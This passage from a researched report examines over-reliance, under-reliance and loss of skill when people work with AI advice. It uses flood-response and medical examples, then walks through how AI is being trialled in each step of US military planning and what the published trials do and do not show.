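Miller accepts that recommendations may be best for decisions made at scale, which would include the street-by-street water forecast. When deciding whether to order an evacuation, the mayor should see that forecast in full, and it is just as accurate without a recommendation to evacuate.

She can still get a recommendation from the AI. She can read the forecast and the evidence, write down what she would do and why, and only then ask what the AI would recommend. This takes a few minutes, which she has when the water is five hours away. If the AI's answer differs from hers, she can ask whether the difference comes from a fact or from how it weighed a false alarm against a flooded street. A fact she had missed is a good reason to change her mind, but a different weighting is a good reason only if she agrees with it on reflection.

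## Preventing over-reliance, under-reliance and loss of skill

During her first flood with the system, the mayor may write down her own plan before she asks for the AI's, but she may have stopped doing so by the fifth. A team that did well in its first tests can come to accept bad advice, ignore good advice, or lose the ability to work without the system. These failures have different signs, and fixing one can make another worse.

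### Following wrong advice

Over-reliance leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something the system did not flag.

Errors of commission usually develop through good experience, because each time the advice proves right, checking it seems less worth the effort. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a new model cuts the AI's mistakes from 10 in every 100 recommendations to 2, while the share that staff catch falls from 60 to 20 per cent. The new model is an improvement, since the mistakes that get through fall from 4 per hundred recommendations to 1.6. But staff used to stop six mistakes per hundred and now stop fewer than one, so the organisation can no longer rely on them as a safeguard.

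Whole organisations can over-rely on a system too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of the British Post Office. Errors in its accounting software, which did not use AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People accepted the software's figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong, even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

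Over-reliance is clearer when a person switches from a right answer to an AI's wrong one, which can only be detected with a record of the person's first answer. Accepting a wrong recommendation does not by itself prove over-reliance, because the person might have made the same mistake alone.

### Missing what the system did not flag

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes how reviewers who work with AI come to treat its failure to flag a problem as evidence that none exists, even when it flagged nothing only because of gaps in its training data or limits on what it can detect. Similarly, if a flood map colours only the streets at risk, a street may be blank because it is safe or because there is no gauge near it.

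The first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, was an omission of this kind. The car failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, and he did not notice the trailer either. A few weeks earlier, Tesla's president had written that when he tested the system, he got so comfortable that he missed his exits while busy with emails and calls.

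Telling people to pay attention won't prevent over-reliance. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) reports that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Omissions are also harder to detect than wrong acceptances. A record of accepted and rejected advice won't include them, because the system gave no advice. The town has to check a random sample of unflagged streets and, after each flood, compare the streets that flooded with the alerts. If twelve unflagged streets flooded and staff had independently spotted the risk on ten of them, staff are still checking for themselves, but if they had spotted none, they are probably relying on the map.

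### Does knowing about AI help?

Training is the usual remedy, but a little knowledge of AI may make people rely on it more. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random. Participants were told that some advisers had been extensively tested and that others were still in testing.

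Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

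The curve shows how often people switched, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures reliance rather than automation bias. Switching less is an improvement only if people reject mainly bad advice, and there is some evidence that they did. Among participants who had done poorly in the practice rounds, switching led to the right answer about half the time for those with little background in AI and nearly 70 per cent of the time for those with the most. However, few people were at the top of the scale, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

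Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point, who learn about AI as part of their course, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. When the AI was wrong on the easier rounds, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the others.

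The cadets' training may be the reason, but the study can't show that. The cadets were much better at the task from the start (77 per cent right in practice, against 52 per cent for the civilians), and although the estimates allow for this, they can't allow for everything that leads someone to choose a military career. The researchers also surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. Neither experiment could measure errors of omission, because participants never had to notice anything the adviser had left out.

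### Patriot and Aegis

An organisation's rules can matter as much as what its people know. The CSET study compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles, can identify them automatically, and can fire without human input, though a person can stop them. The two services ran these systems very differently.

The US Army preferred to run its Patriot missile system in automatic mode because it was faster, and its 2002 guidance made that mode the default. Critics said the Army's training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, in which three people died. In two of them, it had misidentified allied aircraft. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, which is level five on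 the scale of Parasuraman and colleagues. A person had to approve each attack, but this did not work as a check, because the person confirmed the attack on the misidentified target.

The Navy relied more on human judgement. Several qualified sailors helped identify each contact, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had warnings of an attack that weekend.

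Kahn and colleagues conclude that keeping a person in the loop cannot prevent every accident, and that either approach carries risks. A handful of disasters cannot show which is safer without knowing how often each system was used and how often people were right to overrule it or let it fire. The disasters do show that a general instruction to trust the machine, or to distrust it, will be wrong in some cases. The obvious lesson of the Patriot incidents was to question the system more, but doing so would not have prevented the Vincennes disaster.

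### Rejecting good advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this failure in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a person for forecasts such as how well business students would do. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person.

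Logg, Minson and Moore found what looks like the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). People estimating quantities, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm than on advice they thought came from other people.

The two results are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had generally not seen the algorithm fail, whereas participants in the earlier experiments became averse to it because they had seen it make mistakes. People may also prefer an algorithm's judgement to a stranger's but still prefer their own to both. The appreciation that Logg and colleagues found shrank when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among national security professionals, who were less accurate as a result. People may therefore trust a new system too much at first and then too little after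 its first conspicuous mistake, particularly if they are experts. This fits the behaviour of the clinicians who answered first and then rejected most of the AI's useful corrections.

The cadet study probably overestimates under-reliance. It classed 44 per cent of the cadets' trials, and 45 per cent of the civilians', as rejections of correct advice. There were 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so about 524 trials should have included AI advice. The analysis counts 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept that answer had not rejected any advice. Whatever the true figure, the cadets followed bad advice less often but were not clearly better at following good advice.

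One result suggests that telling people how much testing an adviser has had may help them decide how far to rely on it. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Comparable civilians hardly distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). An organisation can give its staff better information than such a description by publishing the AI's record next to their own on the same cases. A hydrologist who remembers one wrong river forecast from the system can then see how often its other forecasts were right, and how she did in those cases.

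### Losing skills that people no longer use

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants and cockpits, but her argument applies to any job in which a machine does the routine work and a person takes over when it fails. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to human operators. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but they may have less because they have spent their shifts watching instead of practising.

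When people are out of practice, the finer points of physical skill, such as timing, fade first. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and can't tell whether the plant or her own handling is at fault. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it. An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing, and someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has no time to build up that picture. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

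She also worried that later operators would never acquire the skills of the first, who had run the plant by hand before they supervised its automation. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might therefore require the most spending on training.

Loss of skill can contribute to aviation accidents, but it is rarely the only cause. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot shut off, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. The CSET study reports concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills. But the cockpit also produced so many alerts that it was very hard to tell what was happening, so lost skill is only part of the explanation.

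### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Hospitals judge endoscopists by the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. Each endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, the centres switched it on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

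Before the doctors began using AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations (226 of 795). After they had begun using it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it (145 of 648). The difference is 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, changes in the mix of patients and longer-term trends as possible causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The doctors may also have been busier and more tired in the second period, when the researchers counted 1,382 eligible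 examinations, 734 of them with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, although these were rare enough that a real change could have been missed.

A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

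| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using the AI when they were tested, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss may therefore be temporary. Another possible reason for the lack of a significant difference is that the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI while they had it. If they paid it little attention, they would not have come to rely on it.

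Together, the studies make it look unlikely that a few months of AI use does lasting damage to experienced doctors' skills, but they leave open whether doctors perform worse on days when the AI is off. If they do, a hospital that measures its doctors' unaided performance after they have become used to AI will find a lower baseline and overestimate how much the AI adds. The hospital should therefore measure unaided performance before introducing the system and keep the result for comparison.

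### Language models and critical thinking

A language model can take over much more of a task than software that draws a box round a polyp. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI tools at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their effort, and it can't show whether their confidence or their level of critical thinking came first.

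Experiments give firmer evidence about learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students and gave some of them access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Compared with students who never had access, they scored 48 per cent higher in practice but 17 per cent lower in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers largely avoided the loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent in a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who did not.

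These participants failed to acquire a skill, which is different from losing one, and neither experiment followed them for long. Still, the results support Bainbridge's worry about the next generation more directly than the colonoscopy studies do. A hydrologist with twenty years of flood experience can probably let the AI write the first analysis, but her trainee should write his own first and then compare it with the AI's.

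### What an override log has to show

Many organisations track how often staff override the AI, because it is easy to count. A low rate may mean the AI is good, that people have stopped checking, or that they are overriding the wrong cases. In this invented log, three district offices each received 200 recommendations on whether to close a road and overrode ten. Later inspection showed which roads had flooded.

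| Office | Override rate | AI was wrong | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice accepted | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| East | 5% | 40 | 9 | 1 | 31 | 32 |
| South | 5% | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

North is using the AI well. Staff caught nine of its ten mistakes and wrongly rejected only one good recommendation. East's overrides were just as sound, but its AI was wrong four times as often, perhaps because the district has fewer gauges, and staff let 31 mistakes through. They need to check more or get a better system. South would have made ten errors by following the AI every time, but made 18 by overriding it. Its staff need to stop acting on whatever leads them to reject good advice, which should be clear from the reasons they gave.

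Setting all three offices a target of 10 per cent would achieve little in North, where only one mistake was left to catch, and would probably make South perform worse. The useful measures are the share of wrong advice that staff override and the share of right advice they accept, which can be calculated only when outcomes are known. When an outcome is never known, as with an evacuation that may have been unnecessary, the entry can still record whether the fact on which staff based the override was true.

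The log should record the reason for each override and its outcome. For at least a random sample of cases, it should also record the answer the person gave before seeing the AI's. Without that answer, reviewers can't tell whether an officer who agreed with the AI thought about the case or just clicked "accept". The sample of unflagged roads needs a separate record.

### Seeded errors, unaided practice and failure drills

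A good system rarely makes mistakes, so waiting for real ones is a slow way to find out whether anybody would notice them. A town can instead run an exercise with planted errors. Some should be wrong recommendations, such as a closure on the wrong side of the river, and some should be omissions, such as a nursing home missing from the list. The exercise should also include correct recommendations that look odd, because otherwise an officer who rejects everything suspicious will get full marks.

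Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert would make them stop trusting it. Errors should therefore be planted only in exercises, not in the live system. Staff should know that an exercise contains more errors than normal work, and should see the answers straight afterwards. If staff catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be from about 48 to 86 per cent, so it takes several exercises to show whether they are getting worse. People are also likely to be more alert in an exercise than at the end of a quiet night shift, so the result should be treated as a best case.

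To maintain skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. The hydrologist could forecast the river herself one day a week, before she sees the system's figure, and score both forecasts against the gauge. The scoring matters because unaided work may not be enough on its own. The Polish endoscopists did almost half their examinations without AI in the second period, and their detection still fell, though AI may not have been the cause. Trainees need more of this practice than experienced staff, but AI can also have a place in their training, as *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) suggests. This small retrospective study of six endoscopists associates AI-assisted training with better performance later.

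The last part of the routine is to rehearse system failures. A blank screen is the easiest to practise because everyone notices it. But as Bainbridge observed, automatic systems can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the situation is beyond control, and a forecast can keep updating from a stuck river gauge. Drills should include both obvious and hidden failures. They should record how long staff take to notice the failure, how long they need to assess the river themselves, and whether they can still reach the gauge readings, maps and phone numbers without the software. If this takes the team ninety minutes, the town needs that much warning before it can safely rely on people to take over. Staff should practise general methods as well as set responses, because they cannot rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen.

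## Planning a military operation with AI

An army brigade has a staff of dozens to plan an attack, many more than the handful of officials who help a mayor plan an evacuation. The staff follow a written procedure, which makes it easier to see which parts of the work AI can take over. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command has already used Anthropic's Claude model in Operation Epic Fury, through Palantir's Maven Smart System.

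The US Army's planning procedure, the military decision-making process, has seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis (usually a wargame), course of action comparison, course of action approval, and orders production. A brigade may finish them within hours. Joint headquarters, which command several services, use a similar process. *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), a paper by Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon, says a plan for a whole region can take up to two years.

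Suppose that on Wednesday a division orders one of its brigades to capture two bridges by dawn on Friday, so that the rest of the division can cross the river. The shortest road to the bridges runs through a town where most of the residents still remain.

### Commander's intent and the running estimate

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, its key tasks and the situation the commander wants at the end. Subordinates use it to decide what to do when the plan no longer fits. For example, a captain ordered to capture a bridge may find it destroyed. If he knows that the division must be able to cross on Friday, he will look for a ford instead of defending what is left of the bridge. The US Army uses the term mission command for this approach, in which subordinates use their initiative within the commander's intent.

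A running estimate is a staff section's continuously updated assessment of its own field, such as intelligence or logistics. The logistics section may know how much fuel is in every truck, but the commander needs a conclusion, such as that there is enough for one crossing but not for a second attempt. According to a 2026 War on the Rocks essay on headquarters staffing, the Army has found that commanders often leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staffs present data without analysing it. AI can keep the fuel figures current all night, but supplying figures faster could make this problem worse unless someone also works out what they mean for the plan.

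### Receiving the mission

Planning starts when the division's order arrives, with its maps, annexes and intelligence reports. AI can summarise the order, pick out the deadlines, draft a timetable and list any missing documents. The commander gives initial guidance and decides how long to spend on planning. By custom, a headquarters uses no more than a third of the available time and leaves the rest to the units below it, so the brigade should finish its plan in about 16 of its 48 hours.

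When this step goes wrong, the battalions get a thorough order too late to plan and rehearse their own part, or the staff discovers it has been working from an old version of the division's order. Time saved with AI therefore helps the operation only if the headquarters passes it on to the battalions by issuing the order earlier, rather than using it to polish slides.

### Mission analysis

In mission analysis, the staff uses the order, the intelligence, its running estimates and the commander's guidance to work out what the order requires and what stands in the way. AI can draft lists of facts, assumptions, constraints, shortages and risks, describe the terrain and the enemy's likely actions, and write the mission statement. The staff must decide which assumptions to accept and which tasks are essential, including tasks the order only implies. For example, the division's order may not mention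 refugees, but somebody has to keep them off the road to the bridges. Mistakes at this stage are often discovered only during the operation, when it becomes clear that a task was never assigned or an assumption was false.

Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial of AI in this step at the US Army Command and General Staff College. A staff of 14 students used the standard methods, with minimal help from AI. Two other students built AI agents on a Palantir platform. The first agent read the whole order and drafted the estimates, tasks and risks. The second handled intelligence. A third combined their work into a timeline, a mission statement and criteria for judging courses of action, and a fourth made the slides.

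The 14 students took about 5 hours (the times given for each part add up to 5.5), or about 70 person-hours. The pair took 2 hours, including one to set up the agents, or 4 person-hours. The article rates the AI brief as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that relied on visuals. The intelligence section scored only 30 per cent because the agents could describe the terrain and the enemy's positions but could not draw them on a map. The agents' problem and mission statements were clearer and more concise than the students'.

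"Equivalence" is an odd measure of quality because a score of 100 per cent meant an exact match with the human product. The AI brief could lose marks for improving on that product, and repeating a mistake from it would not lower the score. The article doesn't say who gave the ratings or whether the raters knew which brief was which, and the trial covered only one scenario, with one team of each kind.

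The agents ran on models of about the level of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, so the trouble with maps may be temporary. It is more worrying that the AI brief omitted some elements, such as risk assessments. The article attributes these omissions to gaps in the agents' instructions. The slide-making agent had little chance of noticing them because it saw only the other agents' output, not the original order. Someone should therefore check the slides before the briefing against the Army's list of what mission analysis must produce.

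Scale AI advertises a smaller time saving. Its web page *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense* claims that mission analysis is 36 per cent faster with its agents but does not cite a study. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of defence news, attributes the figure to an independent test in which teams using AI produced work at least as good as that of control groups. It describes the tester only as a leading defence research organisation and does not give the method or the number of teams, so the claim is unverified.

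An advertisement for the company's e-book, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, applies the same percentage to strategic and operational planning as a whole. But mission analysis is only one of the seven steps. If it takes a third of the planning time, cutting it by 36 per cent shortens the whole process by 12 per cent.

### Developing courses of action

The staff next devises several ways to accomplish the mission, using the mission statement, the commander's intent, the forces available and the enemy's likely actions. AI can propose many options in seconds and check them against fuel, range and timing. The staff must make sure that each option would work and differs meaningfully from the others, and the commander may rule some out early. Ten options that all send the brigade's main force through the town at the same hour give the commander effectively one choice.

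The US Air Force tested AI in this kind of work in 2025, in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In DASH 2, seven teams of developers had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. A general on the programme said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software produced options 400 times as fast.

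Some of the software's options would not have worked. In an example the general gave The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*), the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors like this take more expertise to catch than absurd ones.

The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), says the software was about as accurate as people. That is consistent with the general's remarks if many of the people's options were also unworkable. The account adds that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent.

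Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At two minutes each, an officer would need ten hours to read the solutions to one problem. Checking the solutions therefore takes far longer than generating them, so software has to discard most of them before anyone sees them. The staff should know what rule it uses.

DASH 3 set broader problems, such as long-range strikes and moving aircraft between bases. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), another official account, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of people's. The tools took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

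The comparison favours the software. It sets the best tool against people in general, and the War on the Rocks essay notes that the company behind that tool had cleaned and organised the data beforehand. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. DASH 3 was therefore a weak test of the kind of mistake the general had described after DASH 2. One participating officer called some of the outputs "80% solutions". Still, the 49-point gap is large, and some of it would probably remain with messier data.

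*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes the original version of the US Army Research Laboratory's planning tool of the same name. The tool gave GPT-4 models extracts from military doctrine, along with the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit. The models returned several plans, and a person could ask for changes in ordinary language. The researchers then played the plans out in an adapted version of the computer game StarCraft II, in which a task force had to cross a river. They report that COA-GPT produced sound plans faster than an expert human and other AI methods. But the enemy mostly held fixed positions and hardly reacted, and each unit kept to its first command unless a new plan replaced it.

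The Army took a later version to Project Convergence Capstone 6, its largest experiment, in California in July 2026. DVIDS, the American military's media service, says the tool is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Officers can give it instructions by drawing on a shared map. Drawing is probably a good way to convey where units should go, but a commander's intent is mainly about the purpose of the operation. The announcement gives no results on the quality of the plans. It leaves the tool's effects on staff responsibilities and the skills planners will need to future research.

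### Wargaming the options

In the fourth step, the staff plays out each option, usually as an action, the enemy's reaction and the brigade's counteraction. It draws on the running estimates and an assessment of what the enemy might do. AI can play the enemy, record each turn and run computer simulations. The staff must decide which enemy reactions to take seriously, how far to trust the simulation and what to change in the plan. If every option wins easily, the enemy was probably played too weakly.

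The Pentagon's Thunderforge project concentrates on this step. Breaking Defense (2025) reported when the project launched in March 2025 that it would automate staff work, help to draft plans and run AI wargames of the alternatives. Scale AI, which has the prototype contract, describes agents that let planners set up and run the military's existing simulations by typing requests in plain language. The company said in January 2026 that testing was under way at the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

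Specialists currently have to operate these simulations, and a run can take days. According to Scale AI, rigorous modelling is often the first thing a headquarters drops in a crisis. Scale AI has a product to sell, but if its claim is right, Thunderforge could give staffs a check on their plans that they now go without, which would be a better reason to use AI than faster paperwork.

However, a simulation covers only what its designers put into it. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, the Italian army officer Gallitelli (2025) recalls how American leaders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors, and the counts revealed little about the enemy's determination. A later study found that only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the measure effective. Gallitelli accepts that force ratios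 and casualty estimates are useful, but argues that leadership, morale and surprise are hard to calculate. Running a simulation 100,000 times doesn't solve this, because every run repeats the designers' assumptions, for example that defenders always surrender after losing half their soldiers.

### Comparing and approving

The staff then scores the options using the wargame results and the criteria it proposed during mission analysis. AI can fill in the scores and show how sensitive the result is to each one. The commander has to decide how much each criterion counts. In this invented example, a higher score is better:

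| Option | Speed | Own losses | Harm to civilians | Total, equal weights | Total, speed counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack through the town | 9 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 34 |
| Go round it at night | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 | 29 |

The brigade goes round the town if the criteria count equally, but through it if speed counts three times as much as the others. Neither the wargame nor the AI can show which weighting is right. The game in the COA-GPT experiment gave ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and took away ten for each friendly unit lost, so its designers had already decided that one friendly loss offsets one enemy loss. A comparison has gone wrong if the staff adjusts the weights until its favourite option wins, or if nobody can explain where the weights came from.

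At the approval stage, the staff gives the commander its recommendation and reasons. AI can prepare the briefing and argue against the recommended option. The commander chooses, changes or rejects the options, accepts the risks and revises the intent. Approving individual strikes is a separate decision, often made in much less time. One sign of failure is a commander who approves a plan but cannot explain which risks they are accepting or what would justify abandoning it.

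### Fluent plans and unmade choices

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Christopher Denzel (2026), a US Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, argues that AI makes that failure more likely because language models produce such balanced, complete-looking plans that nobody notices when the commander has not yet chosen between competing aims. A model might write that the brigade will capture the bridges quickly, protect civilians and preserve its strength for later operations. The sentence reads well, but the brigade can't do all three if the fast road runs through the town. If the commander approves it unchanged, the first captain to reach the town will have to choose between these aims.

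Denzel and his colleagues used language models, including Claude Sonnet, to help plan their headquarters' long-term campaign. The headquarters has to prepare forces, manage an alliance and conduct diplomacy, and it answers to different authorities for these duties. The models kept producing tidy descriptions of its role, but each failed in a different way, usually by making one duty secondary to another. Because a new description took little effort, the planners could generate several and study where each one failed. They eventually advised the commander to accept three distinct roles rather than force them into one scheme.

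This first-hand account covers a single headquarters and does not compare planning with and without AI. Denzel acknowledges that staffs wrote evasive plans long before language models existed. His own example also fits his argument slightly awkwardly, since the commander ended up with three roles side by side and no single priority. Denzel replies that this allowed the commander to set priorities within each role.

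He goes too far when he says that algorithms cannot determine which objective should come first. A model will rank the objectives if someone asks, and may give good reasons, but as with the trade-offs in Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, it lacks the authority to commit the force to that ranking. His method is still sound, and a staff can turn it into a test by asking what would change in the plan if the commander reversed the order of two aims. If nothing would change, the plan does not yet reflect a choice between them.

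### Issuing the order

In the last step, the staff turns the approved course of action into an order with annexes for fires, supply, communications and so on. AI can draft the order and annexes and look for contradictions, such as two battalions due on the same road at the same time. The staff has to check that the order still reflects the commander's intent, and the commander has to approve it. An order can also fail less obviously, by being so detailed that subordinates keep following it after its purpose no longer applies.

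The commander can check whether subordinates understand the intent in the same way by asking two battalion commanders separately what they would do if one bridge were destroyed. If their answers conflict, they have probably understood it differently. The simulated units in the COA-GPT experiment didn't need to understand the intent, which is another reason a good score in the game doesn't show that soldiers could carry out the plan.

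*A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) summarises SYNTHComm, a framework that assigns roles to the commander, the staff and AI at every stage of the planning process. This is useful for finding tasks that nobody is responsible for. Experiments are needed to test whether a staff organised this way plans better.

Planning continues after the operation starts, because running estimates show where events have departed from the plan. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is meant to speed up this continued planning. Its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to Edwards (2026) in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with three regional commands, according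 to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, and officials say people will still make the decisions about targets. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, notes persistent concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

At launch, the Pentagon promised rigorous testing, which could include testing how staffs use AI-generated options. When an option arrives within seconds, staff have not had the discussion in which a logistics officer would have said that there is no fuel for it. A commander can still ask for that discussion, but may be reluctant to wait for it when an answer is already on the screen.

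### Do the trials compare the team with the AI alone?

Most of the published trials lack at least one of the three results that a test of complementarity needs:

| Trial | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff College | 14 students, about 5 hours | No figure | Two students, 2 hours, 60% equivalent |
| DASH 2 | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | No separate figure |
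| DASH 3 | 48% viable | 97% viable (best tool) | No figure |
| Scale AI's claim | Unnamed control groups | No figure | 36% faster, unverified |
| COA-GPT (2024) | Expert human | Plans without human feedback | Plans after two fixed instructions |

The Air Force designed DASH 2 to compare people working alone with people using the tools, but the figures it published mainly describe the software's output. Only the COA-GPT experiment was designed to cover all three arrangements, but its human contribution was artificial. To keep the comparison consistent, the researchers gave the same two instructions for every plan that received feedback, one of which was to make both aviation units attack the enemy's aviation. The experiment could measure the value of those two instructions, but not the value of a commander who reads a plan and spots its particular weakness.

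The missing figure for DASH 3 is the share of options that were viable after officers had reviewed them. Suppose a tool produces 97 good options and three bad ones, and a reviewer removes two of the bad options and, by mistake, ten of the good ones. The commander still has 87 good options and only one bad one. Wrongly rejecting an option from a list like this does much less harm than it does in the street-by-street flood forecast, where every rejection of a right answer is an error. Human review could therefore be worthwhile even with a very accurate tool.

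The value of having officers review AI-generated options would depend on whether they can recognise a bad one. Only 48 per cent of people's own options were viable, so it isn't obvious that they can, though checking a plan may be easier than making one. The Air Force could test this by planting errors in the options, such as an infrared weapon chosen for a target under cloud.

### The War College wargames

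*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame about the Pacific, one of two exercises held at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at first, but as soon as they allowed it, the players asked Donovan for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one of them defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

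This fits the experiments on anchoring. It also suggests that delaying people's access to AI is not enough unless they use the time to form their own plan. A running estimate should catch this kind of flaw. If a logistics officer had been required to check the plan against the available resources before the team adopted it, the mistake might have lasted only minutes.

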